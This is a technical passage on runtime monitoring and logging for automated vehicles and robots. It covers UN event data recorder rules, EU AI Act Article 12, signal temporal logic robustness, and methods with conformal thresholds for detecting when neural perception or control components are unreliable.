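Storing all the sensor data is rarely practical. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera running at 30 images a second produces about 190 megabytes a second, or 670 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this greatly, but a vehicle may have a dozen cameras. Recorders therefore tend to keep a short list of events for months and save detailed data only from the seconds around a trigger such as a crash. The UN rules on event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describe a recorder that continuously updates a temporary buffer and saves the relevant data when a trigger occurs.

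For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a separate recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the treaty register of the United Nations (2020). As amended by its 01 series, it requires the recorder to log:

- each activation of the system, and each deactivation with its cause;
- each demand that the driver take over, with the reason;
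- emergency manoeuvres, minimum-risk manoeuvres (the automatic fallback when the driver doesn't respond) and detected collisions;
- severe failures of the system or the vehicle, and lane changes shortly before certain of these events.

Each entry carries a date and a time accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. According to a footnote in the UNECE text, 2,500 timestamps correspond to about six months of use. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard impact tests.

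This record can establish whether the car or the driver was in control, but investigators can learn little from it about why the car acted as it did, because it need not contain camera images or radar readings. The recorder must preserve the order of its own entries, but investigators cannot reliably use its timestamps to match the car's braking with another vehicle's. At 130 km/h, a timestamp error of one second corresponds to 36 metres of travel.

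A new UN regulation for fully automated vehicles goes further. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported its adoption on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027. But in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls the text a draft, Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles as covered, but not pavement delivery robots.

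According to the recommendations summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder in these vehicles should log when the vehicle leaves its operating domain and when a fallback takes over, and store continuous data on motion and sensors around events such as collisions. A correction to the draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. These images could show whether a pedestrian was visible, which a list of events cannot.

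The choice of trigger determines which data a recorder keeps. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a submission from the vehicle makers' and suppliers' associations, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if the recorder has to keep the data for several months, because harmless braking would fill the memory. The objection is sound, although the industry has an interest in cheaper recorders. The associations prefer triggers tied to a detected collision or to the airbag system. But these can miss an event in which an automated car pulls out and a bus brakes hard to avoid it, because the car itself may register neither a collision nor any unusual motion. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research organisation, lists near misses among the events that the data should explain.

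The EU AI Act is much less specific. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the user organisation during operation. Article 12 sets no sampling rate or timestamp accuracy. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

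These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 12 largely does not cover cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate law on vehicle approval.

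The flexible wording lets one article cover very different systems, but a provider could log a great deal and still omit what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. Suppose a remote operator approves a robot's request to cross a road half a second after it appears. An ordinary log would contain a valid approval. An investigator would also need to know what was on the screen, and for how long, to judge whether the operator had checked the crossing.

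## How is closeness to breaking a rule computed?

The crossing margin at the kerb describes a single moment, but many safety rules cover a period. A robot might have to stay more than 10 metres behind a cart for the next 3 seconds, or leave the roadway within 8 seconds of entering it. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Maler recalls in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that he and his co-workers first developed it for analogue and mixed-signal circuits.

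A formula in this language is either true or false of a set of readings. It also has a robustness value, which is positive if the readings satisfy the formula, negative if they violate it, and close to zero if the result is marginal. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the rules for computing it:

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness value |
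|---|---|---|
| *f* > 0 | A quantity *f*, computed from the readings, is positive now | The value of *f* |
| not A | A is false | The value of A with its sign flipped |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| always<sub>[0,3]</sub> A | A is true at every moment of the next 3 seconds | The smallest value of A in that window |
| eventually<sub>[0,3]</sub> A | A is true at some moment of the next 3 seconds | The largest value of A in that window |

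For the rule about the cart, *f* is the gap minus 10 metres, and the formula is always<sub>[0,3]</sub> (gap − 10 > 0). If the robot measures the gap once a second and gets 16, 13, 11 and 12 metres, the margins are 6, 3, 1 and 2 metres. The robustness value is the smallest margin, 1 metre.

Engineers can combine these pieces with "or", which takes the larger of two values. The rule "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, it must exceed 15 metres within 2 seconds" can then be written as always (not (gap < 10) or eventually<sub>[0,2]</sub> (gap > 15)). If the gap readings are 12, 9, 12 and 16 metres, "not (gap < 10)" has the value −1 at the second reading. The gap then reaches 16 metres within 2 seconds, so the "eventually" part has the value 1. The larger value is 1, which means the gap passed the required 15 metres by 1 metre.

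A monitor can give a warning before the value turns negative. If a quantity must stay below a limit, Maler recommends raising a flag when it gets alarmingly close, while there is still time to steer away. With a warning level of 2 metres, the robot behind the cart would receive a warning at the third reading, although it never broke the rule.

The value does not reflect what happened between readings. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that each reading stays valid until the next. If the gap can change by up to 4 metres a second in either direction, it could have dipped to 9.5 metres between the readings of 11 and 12 and broken the rule. With ten readings a second, the largest possible dip below the average of two neighbouring readings falls from 2 metres to 0.2.

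### When part of the window still lies ahead

A live monitor usually has to give a result before the window ends. The rule about the cart is settled after three seconds, but at the third reading the monitor has only the values 16, 13 and 11 metres. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute an interval that contains every robustness value still possible.

Suppose the sensor can measure gaps from 0 to 100 metres. The missing margin for the last second then lies between −10 and 90 metres. The final robustness value is the smaller of this margin and the 1-metre margin already observed, so it lies between −10 and 1.

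If the whole interval is below zero, the robot has broken the rule whatever happens next, and the monitor can raise the alarm immediately. If the whole interval is above zero, the robot is certain to satisfy the rule. An interval from −10 to 1 means either outcome is still possible, and it isn't much help because the lower end only reflects the possibility that the cart suddenly appears at the robot's bumper.

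Knowing how things move can narrow the interval. If the gap can shrink by at most 4 metres in the next second, the last reading will be at least 7 metres and the interval becomes −3 to 1. If the third reading had been 15 metres instead of 11, the last would be at least 11, and the interval would run from 1 to 3. The monitor could then confirm a second early that the robot will keep the rule.

The narrower interval is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds. A cyclist who cuts in between the robot and the cart can shrink the gap by far more than 4 metres in a second. Some monitors use a forecast instead, sometimes with a stated error rate. Deshmukh and colleagues object to filling in missing readings with a predictor, as earlier work did, because nobody can formally trust the resulting value while the data are incomplete.

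### A sliding minimum

To keep the interval up to date, Deshmukh and colleagues break the formula into a tree, with simple conditions such as "gap > 15" at the bottom and the complete rule at the top. Each part of the tree keeps a list of intervals for the moments that still affect the parts above it. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm updates the lists at the bottom and passes the changes upwards. This takes less time and memory than the simplest method, which is to store every reading and recompute everything when a new one arrives.

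The "always" parts of a rule need the smallest margin in a moving window, and the "eventually" parts need the largest. The algorithm finds both with a method by Daniel Lemire. To find the minimum, the method keeps a list of candidates. When a new margin arrives, it deletes every stored margin that is at least as large, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It then adds the new margin to the end of the list and removes the front entry if it has left the window, so the entry now at the front is always the minimum.

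With a window of four readings and margins of 6, 3, 1 and 2, the list is first (6), then (3), (1) and (1, 2). If the next margins are 5, 4 and 7, the list becomes (1, 2, 5), then (1, 2, 4), and then (2, 4, 7) as the 1 leaves the window. Each margin enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per reading stays about the same however long the window is.

The monitor also needs limited memory, since a 3-second window at ten readings a second contains only about 30 values. Even some rules with no time limit need very little memory. For "the gap has always been above 10 metres since the start", the monitor stores only the smallest margin so far.

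Deshmukh and colleagues measured how live monitoring affected simulation time. One test used an industrial model of a diesel engine with more than 3,000 blocks, which took 5 seconds to simulate one second of operation. A thousand runs took 33.38 hours without live monitoring. When the rule required the monitor to follow each run to the end, they took 33.44 hours, about 0.2% more. With a different setting of the rule, the monitor could stop 801 of the runs early, and the total fell to 26.2 hours.

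The other test used robot programs that students had written for an online course. The paper reports an overhead of under 1% of simulation time, but its figures support this for only seven of the nine rules. A rule that detects a robot pressed against an obstacle for 5 seconds added about 2%, and one of the hill-climbing rules added about 10%, or roughly a second of computing per run. The diesel engine's 0.2% overhead also looks small partly because that simulation ran five times slower than real time. On a moving robot, overhead should be compared with the time available in each control cycle, since computing delay can limit how fast the robot can safely travel.

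### Stream monitors for aircraft

Some useful checks involve averages or counts, which stream-based tools such as RTLola provide but basic signal temporal logic doesn't. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister et al., 2024) gives a three-line example. An input stream supplies the altitude, an output stream computes, once a second, the average altitude over the last 60 seconds, and a trigger notifies the operator if that average exceeds 300.

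Like the other noise filters, averaging delays the alarm. If a drone has flown at 250 metres for a minute and then jumps to 400, the average takes 20 seconds to reach 300. But the memory is easy to bound. Because the monitor has to produce an output only once a second, it can store one sum and one count for each of the last 60 seconds, or 120 numbers in total, whether the altimeter reports ten times a second or a thousand.

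RTLola checks a specification for consistency and resource usage, then translates it into a monitor on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) describe how they used it for ARTIS, a family of uncrewed research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. Copilot, which NASA helped to develop, instead generates C programs that use a fixed amount of memory. With both tools, engineers can find out before flight whether the monitor will fit.

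*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) reports a test of Lola, the language from which RTLola developed. On a dual-core computer, Lola processed logs covering up to 15 minutes of flight within seconds, using less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. But the logs were complete before the monitor started, so the test did not include the late or missing messages that a monitor in flight has to handle.

R2U2, another tool for aircraft, typically updates its result once or ten times a second. It can check rules about the past, such as "the heading error has been small for the last 10 seconds", without waiting for more data. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes using R2U2 in a flight simulator to monitor a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre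 line and how far its heading is off. If R2U2 detects a serious violation, it can switch control to a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

The researchers also had to choose the limits. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a given distance of the centre line. With a limit of 30 feet (9 metres) almost no runs succeeded, with 40 feet about half did, and with 50 feet all of them did. The width of the runway has to set the limit, not the success rate, because, as He and colleagues point out, a large limit lets almost every run pass even though the aircraft might veer off the runway. The simulations then show how often the network can keep the aircraft within the limit.

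### Measurement errors, metres and seconds

Errors in the readings carry over to the robustness value, but taking a minimum or maximum, or flipping a sign, never makes them larger. If every gap reading is within 1.5 metres of the truth, the cart's robustness value is too. When the computed value is 1 metre, the true value could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 metres, so the monitor should require a computed value of at least 1.5 metres before it treats the rule as satisfied.

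This correction requires a known bound on the error, and there is no such bound when a detector misses an object completely. If the robot's camera loses the cart after the second reading and the software reports the maximum gap of 100 metres from then on, the readings are 16, 13, 100 and 100. The robustness value rises from 1 metre to 3, even though the robot can no longer detect the cart.

A minimum also does not show how long the danger lasted. Readings of 16, 13, 11 and 12 metres give a robustness value of 1 metre. Four readings of 11 metres give the same value, even though the robot was close to the limit for the whole window.

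Closeness is also difficult to measure when a rule combines different units. Suppose the gap must exceed 10 metres and the time to collision must exceed 4 seconds. If the gap is 13 metres and the time to collision is 6 seconds, the margins are 3 metres and 2 seconds. The rule for "and" takes the smaller number, which is 2, so the time to collision appears to be the tighter constraint. If the gap is measured in kilometres instead, its margin is 0.003, and the gap appears to be tighter. The sign is the same either way, so the pass-or-fail verdict is sound, but the measure of closeness depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

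Engineers can divide each margin by a reference amount, but the choice of amount can change which margin is tighter. Dividing by the limits gives 3/10 = 0.3 for the gap and 2/4 = 0.5 for the time to collision, so the gap has the tighter margin. Dividing by typical measurement errors of, say, 0.5 metres and 1 second gives 6 and 2, so the time to collision has the tighter margin. Keeping the two margins separate and giving each its own warning level is often better.

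### Rules about what a camera shows

Signal temporal logic needs a number for every condition. A gap in metres is already a number, but "the gripper is holding the cup" is harder to express as one. Engineers usually train an extra detector to supply the number. This detector adds errors of its own, and each new concept may need another detector.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose using embeddings to avoid the extra detectors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a condition, for example that the robot has not yet grasped an object. The monitor computes the distance between the embedding of the current camera image and the nearest reference embedding. The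 condition holds if this distance is within a threshold, and its robustness value is the threshold minus the distance. "Not", "and", "always" and "eventually" then work as before.

In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02. The fourth margin is negative, so the robot breaks the rule "the object is always ungrasped" in that frame, in which it does grasp the object.

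The researchers set the thresholds from labelled examples, either by maximising the F1 score or by using conformal prediction. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real occurrences that the monitor detects) into a number between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction uses past examples to set a threshold with a stated error rate. Here the goal is for the monitor to detect, in at least 90% of new runs, every frame in which the condition holds, provided that the new runs resemble the calibration runs.

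The first test of the monitor used 100 runs of a simulated car. For reaching a goal, the F1 threshold gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83. The conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79, a reasonable exchange where a missed detection is worse than a false alarm. The results were worse for entering the zone around an obstacle, which matters more for safety. Precision was only 0.69, so nearly a third of the detections were false, and the conformal threshold reduced recall from 0.94 to 0.92.

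On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the new monitor had an average F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two existing methods that also use embeddings. It did better at stacking blocks (0.897 against 0.852) and worse at picking up and placing an object (0.961 against 0.992). All the methods did poorly at sorting blocks, where the best score was 0.593. With the conformal threshold, the new monitor's average fell to 0.789, no better than the older method's.

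The team also used recordings of real robots from DROID, a public dataset. The monitor scored 0.813 on average and identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, scored 0.390. This comparison is weak because it used only five recordings and a small model from 2024. Even so, Qwen2-VL-2B scored higher than the monitor on the longest task, a chain of four steps, by 0.585 to 0.531.

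Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the network separates the relevant concepts. If the network represents two steps of a task similarly, no threshold can distinguish them reliably. The margins are also hard to interpret, because a value such as 0.006 does not correspond to a distance or time, and an engineer cannot tell from it how soon the robot will break the rule. The method seems better suited to tracking the steps of a task than to keeping a robot away from people, where a distance sensor gives a margin in physical units.

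### Missing and miswritten rules

A margin cannot reveal a danger that no rule covers, such as the glass door mentioned earlier. Maler argues that the rules for a physical machine will always have such gaps. Engineers can list every property that a chip's communication protocol must have, but they have no set of rules that sorts every possible behaviour of an aircraft or a car into good or bad. He therefore suggests using formulas to describe patterns that call for a response, rather than to define all safe behaviour.

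Engineers can also write the wrong rule. He and colleagues describe a formula that should raise an alarm when the taxiing aircraft has a large heading error for more than 10 seconds. It uses the operator "until", where "A until B" means that B must become true within a set time and A must hold at every moment before then. The printed formula requires the error always to be above 10 degrees until it is at most 8 degrees, within 9 seconds. A steady error of 9 degrees violates this immediately, because it is neither above 10 nor at most 8. An error that shrinks smoothly from 11 degrees to 7 also violates it when it passes through 9. A formula that fits the description would be "always, if the error exceeds 10 degrees, then eventually within 10 seconds it is at most 8".

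Language models might make such formulas easier to write. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, notes that industrial requirements are mostly written in ordinary language and that translating them into temporal logic is slow and error-prone. He cites work by Cohen and Peled in which a language model drafts a monitor from an English description and repeated prompts and checks improve it. But language models invent things and misread context, so Ferrando wants people to review the drafts and formal tools to build the monitor. His paper proposes a direction for research and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the drafts are wrong.

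A draft formula can look sensible and still be wrong. For example, a model might translate the instruction "stop within 2 seconds of a red signal" as "eventually within 2 seconds, the speed is zero". A robot could satisfy that formula by halting for an instant and then rolling into the road. The engineer probably meant "eventually within 2 seconds, the speed is zero and stays zero while the signal is red". Running both formulas on a short invented recording of this behavior would show the difference, even to a reviewer who cannot read temporal logic.

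Ferrando also suggests that language models could predict how a situation will continue, so that a monitor can warn earlier. For instance, a model trained on driving logs might predict that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing. If the predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would discard them and return to ordinary checking. However, a wrong prediction that the car will brake could make the situation look safer than it is and lead the monitor to hold back a necessary warning. A cautious design would let predictions trigger extra warnings but never cancel one. Ferrando adds that queries to a language model may take too long for driving, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance.

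## How can a monitor detect that a learned component is unreliable?

A rule about the gap to a cart is useful only if the robot's camera software has detected the cart. That software is usually a neural network, and its wrong outputs can look as plausible as its correct ones. Many networks attach a confidence score to each output, but wrong outputs often have high scores too.

### Why confidence can be high when the answer is wrong

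A network that classifies images computes a raw score for each class it knows. The softmax formula then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and gives them scores of 6, 1 and 0. Its confidence in "pedestrian" is *e*<sup>6</sup> / (*e*<sup>6</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>0</sup>), or 99%.

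Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 also give 99%, even though all three are low and no class fits the image well. Such a network has no "none of these" class, so when a horse walks past, it has to divide 100% among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. One partial remedy is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. It is about 6 in the first case and −4 in the second, so it reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards.

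Training tends to raise confidence as well. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the confidence in the first class is 88%. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 raises it to 98% without changing the answer. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If the first class is correct, doubling the scores reduces the penalty from 0.13 to 0.02. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can keep reducing the penalty by making the scores larger, which also raises the network's confidence when it is wrong. The network used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images but about 6% of its test images.

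*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident estimate even though the features the network normally relies on are missing from its internal representation. It proposes that a monitor check for those features and discard the estimate if they are missing.

### Four other signals

A monitor can compare each new input with the component's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any property falls outside the range typical of the training images. Such checks also flag some ordinary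 images. If each range leaves out 1% of the training images and the properties are independent, the four checks together flag almost 4% of them.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) detect unfamiliar observations with random network distillation, which compares the outputs of two extra networks. The first network has fixed random weights, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but repeatable list of numbers. They train the second to reproduce these numbers on observations from successful runs. It does this well for similar observations but usually badly for unfamiliar ones, so the distance between the two lists measures unfamiliarity.

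Disagreement among models is another warning sign. Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and give them all the same image. If five networks estimate that a pedestrian is between 11.8 and 12.5 metres away, their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are sound. Estimates ranging from 6 to 20 metres suggest that the training data were not enough to determine the distance. But all five networks can make the same error, because they were trained on the same photographs.

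A related method draws several possible actions from a single network and measures how much they differ. Variance can be a misleading measure of this. If a robot can pass an obstacle 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right, and half of its sampled paths take each side, the variance is 1 square metre, although both routes are fine. If the paths are instead spread evenly between those two routes, so that some run straight into the obstacle, the variance is only about a third of a square metre. Römer and colleagues therefore sort the sampled actions into bins and compute their entropy, a measure of how widely they are scattered. The entropy is 1 bit for two equally common routes and 3 bits for an even spread over eight bins.

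A monitor can check a single network for inconsistency over time. If the network detects a pedestrian in two video frames, misses them in the third and detects them again in the fourth, the pedestrian was probably there throughout. A similar check works for robot controllers that plan further ahead than they act. If a robot plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and then plans again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. A large difference between them may mean that the controller is unreliable, but it may also mean that the robot has just chosen between two good routes. These checks also miss errors that persist, such as reading a lit billboard as a green light in every frame.

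The last signal is conflict with an independent sensor. If a neural network estimates from camera images that a runway is 2,000 metres away, give or take 40, and satellite positioning gives 1,700, at least one estimate is almost certainly wrong. This check can catch errors that the network makes confidently, consistently and on familiar inputs, but it requires another way to measure the same thing. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Sometimes a simple sensor can check part of the answer. For example, a robot's gripper that has closed completely is not holding a cup, even if the network's output indicates that it is.

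### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the early research judged monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that monitors should instead be judged by how well they detect the network's errors. Two networks trained on the same images can make errors on different inputs, even though the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

They illustrate the difference by brightening photographs step by step. Their network classified 94% of the original images correctly, then 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness increased. Nobody can say objectively at which step the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image after the first increase in brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

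To find out how much a better detector could help, they simulated a perfect one, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tried it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed objects the network had no class for, while others contained distorted images or images altered to deceive the network. Even with new kinds of objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more errors with the distorted images and the deceptive ones.

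A detector of unfamiliar images could miss a far larger share of a network's errors on a street, where new objects are rare, than in a test where they are common. If a network is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images of new objects, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new objects, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

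Later work adopted this view of a monitor's purpose. For instance, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the images are familiar.

But a monitor cannot detect errors directly, because nobody knows the correct answer while the machine is running. It has to infer them from patterns in past data that may not hold in new conditions. A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. If a delivery robot tested only in summer encounters snow, slowing down is reasonable even if its detector has found every pedestrian so far, because the test results no longer show how often the detector will miss one. I think this is the best reply to Guérin and colleagues. It justifies keeping a check for unfamiliar inputs, although their measure is still the right one for judging how many errors a monitor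 catches.

Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, now treat the approaches as complementary. In their landing system, one monitor uses position and attitude sensors to check that the aircraft is inside its operating domain. A second checks whether the image is unfamiliar. If both checks pass, the runway detector processes the image, and a third monitor checks the detector's internal values for signs of error. Fog, for example, doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the first monitor cannot detect it, but it does change the brightness and edges that the second one checks. The third may catch a detector error even when the image is ordinary.

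The third monitor learns the ranges of the detector's internal values from correct detections only, as Guérin and colleagues recommended, and flags values outside those ranges. In their tests, removing misclassified training images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Each of these signals produces a score, and the monitor needs a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set this threshold so that the false-alarm rate on successful runs stays below a chosen limit.

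Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs and want at most 5% of future successful runs to trigger a false alarm. They keep only the highest score from each run, because one reading above the threshold raises the alarm. They then sort these 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If they instead allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for each reading, a run with 50 independent readings would trigger a false alarm 92% of the time.

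A new successful run brings the total to 100. If it is comparable with the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from 1st (lowest) to 100th (highest). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, 96th to 100th, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with *n* runs before the new one and a target rate *δ*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

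The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it needs enough runs. With 10 runs and a 5% target, the formula gives position 11, which doesn't exist. The lowest rate that 10 runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected. A set with unusually low scores gives a threshold that is too low. With 99 runs, the true rate for a particular threshold usually lies between about 2% and 10%.

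None of this guarantees that the monitor will catch failures. A score made of random noise would meet the 5% target and detect only about 5% of failures. The guarantee covers only the kind of example used for calibration. Engineers could instead calibrate on 99 failed runs, take each run's highest score, and set the threshold at the 5th smallest, which would limit missed failures to 5%. But collecting 99 failures can be dangerous, and the limit would cover only comparable failures.

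Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because the new run is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If a detector's scores rise in snow even when the robot is driving well, a threshold calibrated in summer will cause too many false alarms.

Robust versions of the method allow for a limited shift. If engineers assume that new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, they can calibrate for a 2% false-alarm rate by setting the threshold at the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. The rate in the new conditions is then at most 2% + 3% = 5%. The monitor will usually miss more failures with the higher threshold. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the method can allow for a shift of at most 4 points. Engineers need data from the new conditions to check whether the assumed limit on the shift is reasonable.

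### From a forecast to a safety margin

The same calculation can bound forecast errors. Deshmukh and colleagues objected that nobody can formally trust a robustness value (the signed margin by which a rule is met or broken) when it relies on predicted readings. Conformal prediction partly answers this objection by giving each prediction an error band that contains the true reading with a stated probability.

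The robot in the earlier example must stay more than 10 metres behind a cart for 3 seconds. Suppose its software forecasts gaps of 14, 13 and 12.5 metres at the end of each second. If the forecast is right, the smallest margin is 2.5 metres. To allow for forecast errors, the engineers compare forecasts with actual gaps on 99 past trips and record the largest error over the three seconds of each trip. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 1.8 metres, then on a comparable new trip there is at least a 95% chance that all three gaps will be within 1.8 metres of the forecast. The gaps are therefore likely to be at least 12.2, 11.2 and 10.7 metres, and the robustness value at least 0.7 metres.

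If this lower bound falls below zero, the monitor can raise an alarm before the robot breaks the rule. Some of these alarms would be false, since a negative lower bound does not mean that a violation is likely.

A band of the same width at every step is often wider than it needs to be at the early steps, because forecasts for the next second are usually better than forecasts for the third. Engineers can divide each error by the typical error at that step, which makes the band narrow at first and wider later. They can also skip the band and calibrate the robustness value directly. For each past trip, they subtract the actual robustness value from the forecast one. If the 95th smallest difference is 1.1 metres, the lower bound rises to 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4 metres. This bound is never worse than the equal-width band's, because errors that do not reduce the smallest margin do not affect it.

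The calibration trips must match how the robot behaves now. If the robot starts braking whenever the monitor warns it, the gaps will develop differently than they did on those trips, and the engineers may need to calibrate again.

### Tests on robots that learned from demonstrations

Researchers have recently tested these ideas on robots whose controllers learned by copying human demonstrations. Römer and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER that combines two signals, unfamiliar observations and widely scattered actions. It adds up each signal's score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

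The researchers tested the monitor on five tasks. In three simulated tasks, a robot sorted blocks, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into place, with 1,500 test runs across the three. In two tasks with real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table, with 20 test runs each. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

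The table shows averages over the five tasks. It gives the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the longest run allowed, and only for failures that the monitor detected.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal threshold that varies during the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
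| Both signals, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The paper's main results use the first rule. If a robot succeeded in 95 runs out of 100, this rule would produce about 33 false alarms for every 5 real ones. That might be acceptable if the robot only had to pause, but not if a person had to inspect it each time. Römer and colleagues similarly consider early warnings worth some extra false alarms in surgery, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless and each false alarm takes up a worker's time.

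Even the conformal thresholds produced more false alarms than intended. The target rates ranged from 1% to 10%, but averaged over these targets, false alarms occurred on 13% to 16% of successful runs. The guarantee did not cover most test runs because the researchers had deliberately changed the objects or starting positions. They had also trained and calibrated the unfamiliarity detector on the same successful runs, which can make the threshold too low.

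On the real robots, the first rule caught every failure. In the pretzel task, it caught all 10 failures and raised false alarms on 3 of the 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the threshold type and the number of steps to add up based on results from these same tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tasks.

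*SAFE* (2025) tests a monitor for general-purpose robots that follow written instructions such as "close the drawer". The monitor is a small network that reads the robot model's internal values and estimates how likely the run is to fail. Unlike FIPER, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. The researchers used a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained the monitor on 10 of the tasks and kept the other 3 to test whether it worked on new tasks.

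The results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. On the real arm, the monitor's AUC was 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. The robot model's own confidence in its least certain output was close to random guessing, at 54% on familiar tasks and 49% on new ones. A version of random network distillation reached 62% on familiar tasks and 46% on new ones. This supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues, because if every new task looks unfamiliar, a monitor cannot use unfamiliarity to predict which runs will fail.

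*SAFE* also calibrated its alarm thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. In three of the five sets of tests, the false alarm rate exceeded the target.

The researchers compared the time of each alarm with when a person watching the video would have taken over, and the alarm often came first. In one simulation, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Such an early alarm probably reflects a difficult starting position more than a mistake by the robot, but it still gives an operator time to choose another task.

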